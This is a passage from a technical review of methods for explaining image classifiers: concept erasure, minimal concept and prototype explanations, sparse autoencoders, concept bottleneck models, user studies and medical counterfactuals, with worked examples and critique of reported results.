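where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which plays the part of 1/G even when some concept vectors are combinations of others. In the example, Ortho gives (0, 1.25), with a harbour score of 0 and a sea score of 1. To keep the sea score, it had to raise the second number from 0.5 to 1.25, which may be more than any real photograph produces. An edited representation can therefore be out-of-distribution, just as an edited image can.

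They compare Ortho with two existing methods:

- SpLiCE rewrites the representation as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights, sets the weight of the erased concept to zero and adds up the rest. The rewriting alone can change the prediction before anything is erased. This happened so often with VGG19 that the researchers didn't use SpLiCE for that network.
- LEACE learns from labelled examples how to edit representations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept any more, again with as little change as possible. It needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts, which makes it slow.

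Translating between the two spaces causes further losses. The researchers trained separate detectors on the classifiers' own representations and applied them to hand-picked images before and after erasure. The table gives the detector's score for "horns".

| Network | Original | Translated to CLIP and back | With "wings" erased | With "horns" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
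| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Erasing "horns" lowered the score more than erasing "wings" did, so the edit was fairly selective. But the score stayed well above zero, so a concept with zero strength in CLIP's space may be only weakened in the classifier being explained. The remaining score doesn't prove that horns are still represented, because the detectors may partly respond to other cues that go with horns. For VGG19, the translation itself lowered the score more than the erasure did. The researchers counted the check as passed if the score fell at all.

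### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues can use the earlier logical definitions almost unchanged with concepts as units. A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever of the other concepts are erased. A concept-based contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Each concept is either kept or erased, so the guarantee covers a finite number of cases, although 300 concepts still allow 2^300 combinations.

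The researchers avoid testing them all by assuming that the head is monotone, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction if it already matches the original. A set is then sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept is erased, which takes one run to check.

They tested this assumption on ten groups of images. They took the 50 most widely shared explanations in each group, applied each to five images, and restored ten random concepts one at a time. Eight groups had enough images for the test of sufficient sets. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1% of cases, and in less than 73% of cases for four of the eight groups. The researchers regard this as probabilistic support for the assumption. That seems generous for the worst group, satellite pictures of rivers that ResNet18 had labelled "annual crop", where restoring concepts changed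 the prediction almost half the time. These abductive explanations show that a set is sufficient when everything else is erased, but not that it remains sufficient when some of the other concepts are restored.

The researchers also prove that contrastive explanations don't depend on this assumption. If a set is minimal, the label changes only because all of it is erased, so one run is enough to check the change. This is correct, but one of their search methods shrinks sets one concept at a time, which doesn't guarantee a minimal set when the head isn't monotone.

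They use three search methods. The simplest tests every single concept and every pair. The second, XpEnum, uses the duality between the two kinds of explanation to find both at once. The earlier example with a ship, water and a harbour shows how it works, if we treat these as three concepts with the same scores and a threshold of 0.8:

1. Keep nothing. The score is 0.02, so erasing all three concepts undoes the prediction. Shrinking this set one concept at a time leaves {harbour} as a contrastive explanation.
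2. Every sufficient set must now contain the harbour. Keeping only the harbour gives 0.35, so erasing ship and water undoes the prediction. Shrinking this set leaves {water}.
3. Every sufficient set must contain both harbour and water. Keeping these two gives 0.81, so {harbour, water} is an abductive explanation.
4. Any other candidate would contain this set, so the search is complete.

With hundreds of concepts, the search rarely finishes, and the researchers stop it after 250 rounds. Their third method, XpSatEnum, pools the explanations found for a group of images and tests each one on every image in the group. With Ortho, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, while XpSatEnum took about five hours on average.

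### From ships to satellite pictures

Canizales and colleagues explained five classifiers. One was CLIP itself, which picks the class whose caption best matches the picture. The other four were a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each of two image collections, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT. RIVAL10 has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT has satellite pictures of ten types of land. Each experiment covered up to 700 images with the same true class and the same predicted class, such as correctly labelled ships or trucks labelled as something else.

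The researchers drew the vocabulary from about 13,000 words common in photo captions. They kept words with a clear dictionary meaning, dropped near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, and for each network chose the 150 to 300 words with the greatest average strength, positive or negative.

They then erased the whole vocabulary at once. If the prediction doesn't change, the vocabulary lacks something the classifier can use. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing 150 words was enough to change the prediction for at least 75% of images with each erasure method. A vocabulary chosen by how often words occur in captions needed 650 words to do as well. The main experiments included only images that passed this kind of check, so their results don't apply to images the vocabulary can't explain.

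Within each group, a few explanations applied to most images. In each of the four groups in the main analysis, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image. When the researchers split a group in two, the most frequent explanations in the two halves usually matched. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

Some of this follows from the method. An image with hundreds of explanations is easily covered, because only one of them has to be on the short list. Longer sets tend to fit fewer images because every concept in the set must have the same sign in each image.

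The erasure method greatly affected the explanations. The table shows the most widely shared contrastive explanations and the share of images each applied to. A minus sign marks a concept with negative strength.

| Images | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | drive, −flight, −animal, −wild, −hunter, −farm: 19% | Civic: 47% | wheel, −barrier: 89% |
| Deer, CLIP | wildlife, hunting, rack, forest: 24% | goat: 41% | hunting: 58% |
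| Frogs, CLIP | reptile, insect, snail, −pigeon, −beef, −wheat: 10% | reptile: 99% | insect, −monarch: 78% |

Ortho preserves the score of every concept it doesn't erase, so related words can sustain the prediction, and several have to be erased together to change it. LEACE removes any information a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, which probably weakens related concepts too. Someone who used only Ortho would conclude that "frog" depends on a mixture of evidence, while someone who used SpLiCE would conclude that it depends on "reptile". Neither result is wrong, because the methods differ in what they count as removing a concept.

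To judge plausibility, the language model Gemini 3 Pro marked each word as relevant or irrelevant to the class. Most of the explanations were at least partly plausible. Plausible explanations were most common for CLIP and least common for VGG19, perhaps because VGG19's representations are harder to translate. But some of the most widely shared explanations contained irrelevant words, such as {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} for "ship". For ResNet18 on satellite pictures, "plate" alone was sufficient in 99% of the "annual crop" images.

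A flat field may resemble a plate in some way that the network uses. It seems more likely that a vocabulary taken from everyday captions has no good word for what the network detects, so the explanation uses the nearest available word. An irrelevant word can therefore indicate a shortcut in the classifier or a gap in the vocabulary. A relevant word doesn't show that the network uses that concept, because the language model judged only whether the word suits the class.

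### When one picture has hundreds of explanations

The pooled search with Ortho found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets and 1,602 minimal necessary sets per car photograph. For each picture of a lake that VGG19 had labelled "pasture", it found more than 10,000 sufficient sets. All of these sets passed the search's test of minimality.

Such numbers can arise easily. If any 3 of 12 concepts are enough, there are 220 minimal sufficient sets. If a prediction needs three ingredients and the vocabulary has five related words for each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sets with much the same meaning. The car vocabulary included "taxi", "van", "wagon" and "Civic", so the count reflects redundancy in the word list as well as in the network.

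The counts are also incomplete. For the same car photographs, XpEnum found about 43 sufficient sets per image, and the search limited to pairs found 216. A concept missing from the sets found may therefore still be relevant. Erasing only that concept is a simpler way to test whether the network needs it. If the prediction changes and the head is monotone, the concept must belong to every sufficient set, including those no search has found.

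### What "harbour is enough" means

The finding that "harbour" alone can be enough for "ship" means that "harbour" is enough together with whatever the listed words don't capture, because Ortho and LEACE leave that part of the representation in place. Canizales and colleagues had dropped words too close to the class names, so the list has no entry for the ship itself, and any evidence about a hull that no listed word captures is present in every test. This remainder isn't enough by itself, since erasing the whole list changed the label for the images they studied. SpLiCE leaves no remainder because it rebuilds the representation from listed concepts alone, but it also discards any evidence that those concepts can't express.

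The "harbour" direction may overlap with the "ship" direction, because CLIP learned the word "harbour" from captions of pictures in which harbours and ships often appear together. If so, keeping "harbour" would also keep part of the evidence for a ship.

A concept can be necessary inside the network even when the part of the picture that shows it is not. In one experiment, researchers took contrastive explanations such as {sea, freight} for ships and used an image generator to remove those things from photographs. The network kept its original label for 96% of the edited images, and the removed concepts still had positive strength in the representation. The researchers suggest that the encoder infers the sea from its surroundings. Another possibility is that the "sea" vector partly responds to the ship. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

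### Prototypes as units

Units that are already part of the classifier need neither the word list nor the translation. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) study ProtoPNet, which stores patches from training images as prototypes. Each prototype's activation measures its best match anywhere in the image, and the class scores are weighted sums of these activations. ProtoPNet presents the prototypes with the highest activations as its explanation.

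The example of choosing between emperor and royal penguins shows why this can mislead, because the labels are for the reader and the network has no access to them.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

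The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the answer is royal. ProtoPNet could explain this answer with the royal beak, which has the highest activation. But if the emperor beak and neck patch had activations of 6 and 7, the emperor score would be 137 and the answer would change to emperor. The explanation would stay the same, because the royal beak would still have the highest activation.

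An abductive latent explanation is a set of such internal facts that guarantees the class. One can find such a set by fixing activations in order from the highest, since every other activation can then be no higher than the last one fixed. If we fix the royal beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3, the others lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for "royal" has the emperor beak and belly at 3 and the crest at 0. Royal still scores 95 to emperor's 81, so the two activations are enough. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, but fixing it helps because it limits how high the remaining activations can be.

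A second method uses distances. If a piece of the image is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the piece must be between 4 and 6 from the second prototype. A few known distances can therefore limit many unknown ones. The method adds pairs of an image position and a prototype until the class is certain, then removes any pairs that aren't needed to keep it certain. Neither method needs the slow proof programs used for pixels.

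The table shows the average size of the explanations for correctly and wrongly classified images. The distance figures for all datasets except CIFAR-10 come from five images per class.

| Collection | Highest activations, correct | Highest activations, wrong | Distances, correct | Distances, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Oxford Pet | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
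| CUB-200 birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The first method counts prototypes, while the second counts pairs. For the birds, each prototype corresponds to 49 pairs, so an explanation with 217 prototypes is much larger than one with 671 pairs. The explanation for a wrongly classified bird includes all 98,000 possible pairs.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations with ten prototypes are misleading. Their averages show that ten are often too few, but correctly classified cars need 12 on average, so many of them could need fewer than ten. They also see the large size of the explanations as a discovery about the networks rather than a limitation of the method. That may be only partly true, because the guarantee covers every combination of activations within the limits, including combinations that no image could produce. A smaller set might be enough for all real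 images.

### A guarantee for individual neurons

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to ordinary networks. Its units are the neurons just before the last layer, each of which produces one number, its activation. The method requires the last layer to be linear and the activations to stay within known limits, here 0 and 1.

For the predicted class and one rival, let w_i be the difference between their weights for unit i, let d be the difference between their constant terms, and let x_i be the unit's activation. If the units in a set S keep their activations and the others may take any value from 0 to 1, the predicted class leads by at least

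Γ(S) = d + (sum of w_i·x_i over the units in S) + (sum of min(0, w_i) over the other units)

This is the worst-case margin. If it is above zero, S guarantees that the predicted class beats the rival. Suppose d is −1 and there are three units.

| Unit | Weight difference | Activation | Worst case if free | Value if fixed | Gain from fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
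| 3 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

With every unit free, the margin is −1 − 1 = −2. Fixing all three adds 4.8 and gives the actual lead of 2.8. The search starts with all three fixed and repeatedly frees the unit with the smallest gain, as long as the margin stays positive. Freeing unit 3 leaves 2.0, and freeing unit 2 as well leaves 1.0. Freeing unit 1 would bring the margin down to −2, so the search stops. Fixing unit 1 is therefore enough to guarantee the class, while fixing only units 2 and 3 is not enough because it gives a margin of −0.2.

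With several rivals, every margin must stay above zero, and a unit that matters little against one rival may matter a lot against another, so the result depends on the order in which the search frees the units. The researchers tested three orders on a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds using 512 units. The explanations contained 354 units on average with the most careful order, 372 with a much faster one that frees the units with the smallest total gain first, and 434 with no particular order. Even with the most careful order, the explanations contained 69% of the units on average. Canizales and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were most accurate with explanations of at most eight concepts.

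Hoarau and colleagues use the word "concept" for whatever makes a neuron active, whether or not a person could recognise it. They acknowledge that a neuron can mix several properties and that several neurons can encode the same one. They make the result readable by turning the selected neurons into a heatmap with DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, two standard attribution methods. Fixing 354 activations is guaranteed to fix the class, but keeping the highlighted pixels is not. They assessed the heatmaps only through examples.

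The guarantee also depends on the limits on the activations. Many networks use ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit, so one would have to estimate limits from sample images, which weakens the guarantee to a statistical one.

### Looking for cleaner units

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network designed to split mixed neurons into separate properties. It rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a longer list, called its dictionary. It learns these features by being trained to reproduce the original representation as closely as possible. This training does not require a feature to match a human concept.

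Klotz and colleagues tested whether features match human labels, using photographs in which people had marked either the properties of birds or the objects in everyday scenes. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on representations from the vision networks CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the images in which a feature was active with the images that had a given label.

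One concept often spreads over several features, so the researchers match each label to a group of up to three and count the concept as present if any of them is active. Groups matched the labels better than single features did. Suppose, for example, that a label applies to 100 images. One feature is active in 60 of these and another in 30 different ones, and neither is active anywhere else. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of labelled images found, is 0.75 for the first feature, 0.46 for the second and 0.95 for the two together. But the rule doesn't suit concepts that require several features at once. The researchers give the example of "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, where the rule would count every bird with either.

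A feature could also match a concept by responding to something that merely accompanies it. A further test therefore checks whether the matching features switch on or off with the edited property in the image pairs described earlier. If the edit turns a plain breast into a spotted one, and the features for "spotted" switch on in 40% of the pairs while those for "plain" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test, but several popular measures of feature quality failed to distinguish them reliably from trained ones.

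Larger dictionaries offered more candidates and often matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size their features tended to respond less reliably to the edits. In TopK, a common design, the match with bird labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend medium-sized dictionaries. On the bird photographs, every autoencoder scored well below a simple classifier trained directly on the labels, so the representations contained information about the properties that the features didn't isolate.

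A feature that matches no label may still represent a real property that the annotators didn't label. The tests also cover only the encoder. They show that a feature follows "spotted breast", but showing that a classifier uses the feature to name the bird would require erasing it and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Putting concepts back into the picture

Concept vectors can also show where a concept appears. Elisha and colleagues use a language model to generate properties for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. They then use a segmentation network to find these properties in the photographs. They keep a property if the network finds it in at least 15% of a class's images and it covers enough of the object. Each property's concept vector is the average representation of 100 segments that show it minus the average representation of 100 segments that show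 other properties.

For a new image, ConEx maps where the network's activations match the concept and which positions support the predicted class. It multiplies the two maps, so only places high in both stand out. To combine the maps of several concepts, it weights each by the share of the class probability lost when the concept's region is filled with zeros. The method therefore still depends on removing pixels and has all the problems of a black or grey fill, even though the researchers take care to avoid such fills when they build the concept vectors.

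ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores of the methods tested. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its insertion area was 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the next-best method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. Its advantage was larger in a user study, where 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, while guessing would give 20%. The study measured how well people recognised the concepts and did not test whether they understood the prediction better.

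The researchers consider it an advantage that their concepts keep explanations away from accidental background cues, but this is a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts. A language model asked about ships will probably suggest hulls and masts, and the requirement to cover the object discourages concepts from its surroundings. So if a classifier relies on the harbour, its explanation may contain only parts of the ship.

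### Building the concepts into the classifier

One can also design a classifier that has to use concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores. Most such models score the whole image, so they don't show where a concept appears. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, add this information. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for an image and two other networks to find and outline them. It scores the concepts in each region, turns them into evidence for each class, and computes

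class score = sum over regions of (attention weight × evidence)

The attention weights sum to one. Each term is the amount one region added, and it divides further into an amount for each concept plus a constant. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation and needs no separate attribution method.

In the Waterbirds image collection, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the model was right 72.0% of the time, against 65.1% for the best of the other concept-based models tested. Some methods without concepts did better. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the model was right 85.3% of the time, the best result among the concept-based models.

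Knowing exactly how much each region contributes to the sum doesn't show what would happen if a region were missing. Suppose two regions have attention weights of 0.5 each and evidence of 4 and 2. They contribute 2 and 1 to the class score, which is 3. Without the second region, the first gets all the attention and the score rises to 4, even though the second region's contribution was positive. To find out whether a region is necessary or sufficient, one has to remove regions and run the model again.

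The concept names also need checking. Training encourages the model's concept scores to agree with CLIP's, but it also rewards correct classification, so the score labelled "webbed feet" may carry other information that helps classification. The model computes its attention weights from the full description of each region, not from the concept scores, so the list of concepts doesn't fully explain why one region counts more than another.

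## Choosing units for a given job, and checking the choice

No set of units suits every job. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a shortcut can work with units that a doctor couldn't understand, and a list of named concepts may leave out the cue the developer is looking for. Six criteria help with the choice, and each has a check that needs little more than the classifier, some photographs and a few volunteers.

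### Six criteria and their checks

| Criterion | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A unit can be removed cleanly | Remove random regions of similar size and shape, using two different fills | The label changes about as often as it does for the units |
| The units together cover what the model uses | Remove all the units at once, then keep all of them and remove everything else | The label survives the removal, or disappears when all the units are kept |
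| They are few enough to search | Time 100 runs of the classifier and work out how long 2^n would take | The search has to stop early |
| The explanation survives small changes in how the units are drawn | Shift the grid, change the number of superpixels or reword the concept list | The new explanation overlaps the old one little more than a random choice would |
| People can name them | Show several people examples of each unit and ask for one or two words | The answers differ, or different units get the same name |
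| They match distinctions the model makes | Change one property in many photographs and record how the score moves | The score rises about as often as it falls |

With a convolutional network, a region can also be removed without a fill. Grobrügge and colleagues pass the mask through the network together with the photograph and discard the activations that come only from covered pixels. They include a narrow band around each region in the first layer's input, because a small part such as a tyre would otherwise lose its shape. If a region covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it so that the edge of the background doesn't reveal the object's outline.

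Regions that fill the whole picture pass the coverage check automatically, but lists of objects or concepts can fail it. Grobrügge and colleagues also measure coverage inside the network. They split the final layer's weights for a class into one part per concept and a remainder. In one illustration, the concepts have a completeness score of 0.66, so about a third of what the class score depends on is not covered by any of the concepts. The method works only if all later calculations are linear.

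A list of concepts that is short enough to search may still be too long for people to read. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite earlier work in which people preferred to see 32 concepts or fewer. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) offers a direct way to choose the number. It asks people to recognise the concepts and predict the model's output, and compares the results for explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts and for one made of ten example images.

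Two kinds of test show whether people can name the units. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked 72 people to pick another image that fits a concept, to find the image that doesn't belong in a set, and to name the concept in one or two words. Grobrügge and colleagues had 41 people match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. People were right 70% of the time with concepts built from the Segment Anything Model's outlines, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, an older method that does not segment the image. Guessing would give 20%, though the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

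The names participants gave showed that many of MCD's concepts for a class looked alike, a problem their ratings had not shown. Participants called 50% of its concepts recognisable, but the figure fell to 38% when each concept also had to get a name of its own. A very similar study by Elisha and colleagues found 58% accuracy for ACE, compared with 43% here, so these percentages are useful only for comparing methods within a study.

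The last criterion is the easiest to get wrong. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested it with computer-drawn pictures of two blocky animals that differ mainly in whether their legs point inwards or outwards. The researchers could change one property and leave everything else the same. The table shows how often a change altered the label, and how well the change predicted the shift in the score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

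| Property changed | Label changed | Score predicted by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the background colour altered the label almost as often as changing the block shape, but in no consistent direction. Counting changed labels would therefore have made the two features look similar, although the classifier had learned to use block shape and not background colour.

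For concept vectors, Elisha and colleagues propose two quicker checks. The first measures how closely a vector's direction matches that of new examples of its concept. For a ResNet-50, the average cosine was 0.68 with their vectors and 0.53 with ACE's. The second compares the vector with the direction that raises the class score fastest. Like TCAV, this second check measures only the effect of a small step.

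The criteria often conflict, most obviously over how large the units should be.

### Merging two units in the ship example

The invented ship classifier shows how much the choice of units can matter. With ship, water and harbour as separate units and a threshold of 0.5, no single unit is sufficient or necessary, and every pair is both. If water and harbour are merged into one unit, "background", that unit alone scores 0.81, so it is sufficient. The ship alone scores 0.45, so the background is also necessary, and the ship is still neither sufficient nor necessary.

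The three possible mergers give equally clear results, but one suggests that the classifier ignores the ship and the other two contradict this.

| Units merged | Score with only the merged unit | Score without it | Unit that now looks irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and harbour | 0.81 | 0.45 | Ship |
| Ship and harbour | 0.75 | 0.30 | Water |
| Ship and water | 0.70 | 0.35 | Harbour |

Whichever two units are merged, the merged unit is both sufficient and necessary, and the remaining unit looks irrelevant. Choosing which two to merge therefore means choosing one of three equally good explanations before the search begins.

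Some of the result does carry over to finer units. If keeping the background preserves the label, keeping the same pixels still preserves it when they are split into water and harbour, provided the fill is the same. The background is therefore still sufficient, but it may not be the only explanation, and parts of it may be superfluous. At a threshold of 0.8, merging ship and water makes the merged unit necessary, even though the water is the only necessary part of it.

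A report should therefore separate what the selected units can do from claims about what the other units can't do. It should also give the result for at least one finer and one coarser division. For the ship, two sentences are enough: "With three units, any two are sufficient and necessary at 0.5. With water and harbour merged into a single background unit, that unit alone is sufficient and necessary at 0.5." When there are only a few units, it is better to give the full table of scores so that readers can try any merger themselves.

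### What people can do with heatmaps, regions and concepts

Carter and colleagues found that people could rarely classify a picture from the few pixels a network needed, but that doesn't show which explanations help people understand a network. Experiments testing whether explanations help have mostly been discouraging for heatmaps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, asked 50 people whether a network relied more on an image or on its caption. With heatmaps, they answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

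In Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's prediction made them more accurate. Adding an attribution map did not significantly change their accuracy or trust, even when the map was random. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) found that maps could make people less accurate. People who had to guess which wrong label a classifier had chosen were right 63% of the time with maps and 73% without them.

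Sixt and colleagues compared more elaborate explanations in a preregistered study with 240 people, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. Participants judged whether each of five properties of the blocky animals was relevant to the classifier. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures that change gradually until the label changes. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions.

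| Explanation | All answers correct | Animal colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts as highlighted regions | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The difference between concepts and the plain grid was very large (effect size r = 0.78, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum). Counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly overall (r = 0.09). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but slight changes in the background misled some participants.

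Guessing would give 50%, so the highlighted concepts pushed people towards wrong answers. This is probably because colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. The result therefore counts against showing properties as regions, but not against concepts in general.

Furby and colleagues tested showing concepts as a list of words beside a concept bottleneck model's prediction. In one of their two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, all but the first with a model's advice. With an accurate model, people chose the best move 91.0% of the time if they saw its concepts, such as the value of their hand, and 84.6% if they saw only its suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall benefit was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the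 researchers used a one-sided test and made many comparisons.

Some participants could also correct the concepts and watch the prediction change. This did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = 0.27). Their corrections often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's prediction, because the model weighted the concepts differently than the participants did.

In the other study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Their accuracy was 81.7% with attribution maps added to the concepts and 75.0% with concepts alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). When they made no corrections, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of excessive trust, but the agreement may be high partly because people correct a model mainly when they already doubt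 it.

How the units are presented also matters. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people use mock-up heatmaps, concept charts and prototypes for a bird classifier. The static concept charts confused 16 of them. Participants significantly preferred displays that named or located a bird part when they pointed at the explanation. This suggests showing each unit's name and location, but the study didn't measure whether people could then predict a real classifier's output.

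Ratings are a poor substitute for such a measurement. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether attribution maps gave "sufficient information" and whether they trusted the classification. High ratings would show that people like the maps. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

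Replacing people with language models is also risky, because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models can predict a model's answer without using the explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a sounder design, recruiting 1,150 people and comparing real explanations with no explanation and with an uninformative map. The uninformative map shows how much of any benefit comes from having something to look at.

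### Auditing for a shortcut

An audit can start without any units of explanation. Sorting a few dozen photographs by the classifier's score may reveal that all those scored highly as "ship" contain cranes. The grid used by Sixt and colleagues also needs only the classifier's outputs, and it did better than highlighted concepts.

Regions and objects are the best units for the next step, including everything around the object named by the label. Whoever draws them should work from the picture rather than from a list of what a ship is supposed to have. Grobrügge and colleagues found "human hands" among the concepts for the class "tailed frog" because the Segment Anything Model outlines whatever is in the picture. Finding the hands doesn't prove that the classifier depends on them, so the auditor should hide them in new photographs, using the same controls as for the stop sign's pole.

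If the suspected cue is a property such as colour, counterfactuals are better than regions. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. It then adds a step that is useful for audits, searching again while blocking the changes it has already made. In the paper's illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. One counterfactual removes the bow tie, and the next must keep it and removes the hat instead. A single counterfactual could have left the auditor believing there was only one shortcut.

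The researchers also used their counterfactuals to make a classifier rely less on such cues. But a generator can alter only what it can produce, so failing to find a shortcut this way is weak evidence that none exists.

### Comparing two architectures

Comparing two networks requires units that are the same for both. This rules out neurons and activation segments, which are specific to each network. Regions drawn by people or by a separate segmentation network are the simplest choice. The removal method must also be the same. Dropping tokens from a transformer but painting grey patches on the images given to a ResNet would make it unclear whether a difference in the results came from the architecture or the removal method.

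Named concepts can also be used to compare two networks if both use the same list. Canizales and colleagues report the share of images in a group to which each explanation applies. For one group of car photographs labelled by a ResNet18, "taxi" alone was sufficient in 86% and the absence of "flight" in 88%. One could compute the same shares for a VGG19 and compare them. But the researchers chose a separate vocabulary for each network, so a fair comparison would have to combine the two lists. It would also have to check how much each network loses in the translation to CLIP's space, since VGG19 lost much more in their test with "horns".

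When comparing architectures, the most important control is a second copy of each network, trained from a different random start. Carter and colleagues found that even two copies of a ResNet-18 often couldn't classify images from the pixels that were enough for the other. If explanations of a transformer and a ResNet overlap by 0.30, and those of two ResNets overlap by 0.32, we learn almost nothing about architecture from the comparison.

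### Explaining a medical image

A doctor may ask why a classifier found no tumour in a scan. Minimal sufficient sets are awkward here, because the absence of a tumour has no particular location. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead looks for a small change that would make the classifier report disease, without using an image generator:

1. Find the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased.
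2. Look up the sufficient or complete pixel set that ReX has found for that image, and list its pixel values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-looking image, at the centre of that pixel set or wherever a doctor chooses.
4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle a little towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Increase the change until the label flips or the image differs too much from the original. If the label hasn't flipped, try a larger rectangle.
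6. Smooth the edges of the successful change.

The unit is thus a region the doctor can choose, and the method changes the region's content instead of hiding it. The researchers tested the method on all 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled healthy, rightly or wrongly. An attempt succeeded if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. They measured this distance with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. The version with complete sets succeeded for 85% of the brain scans at a limit of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin images at a limit of 0.48.

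At these strict limits, it did better than two methods that use image generators. At looser limits on the skin images, the generators succeeded more often but altered the pictures much more. One generator also turned different patients' images into very similar pictures, which reflect the generator more than the classifier.

The method transfers pixel values from the diseased image but not their arrangement, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. A pixel set may be sufficient because its bright pixels form a ring, but the list of values keeps only their brightness. The altered image therefore shows a change that flips this classifier's label, but it doesn't show that the classifier is responding to the same evidence in both images. The published pseudocode also smooths the image after the last run of the classifier, so a user should run the classifier again on the smoothed image.

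Bender and colleagues don't require the change to look like a real tumour. An auditor wants to know if a meaningless grey smudge makes the classifier report disease, though the same smudge may be no help to a doctor treating a patient. They also question the preference for the smallest change. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth clearly than alter many unrelated pixels faintly. They have not yet tested their images with clinicians.

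Attribution maps in this setting need a separate check. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) replaces the weights in a classifier's last layers with random values and compares the maps for 200 X-rays before and after. If the maps hardly change, they don't depend on what those layers learned, and a doctor shouldn't use them to judge the diagnosis.

### When the evidence has no boundary

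Some evidence is spread over the whole image, such as a faint haze across both lungs, and no outline can separate it from the rest. The unit can then be an attribute that an image generator adds or removes. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define two probabilities for such an attribute:

necessity = P(removing the attribute undoes the prediction | both are present)

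sufficiency = P(adding the attribute produces the prediction | both are absent)

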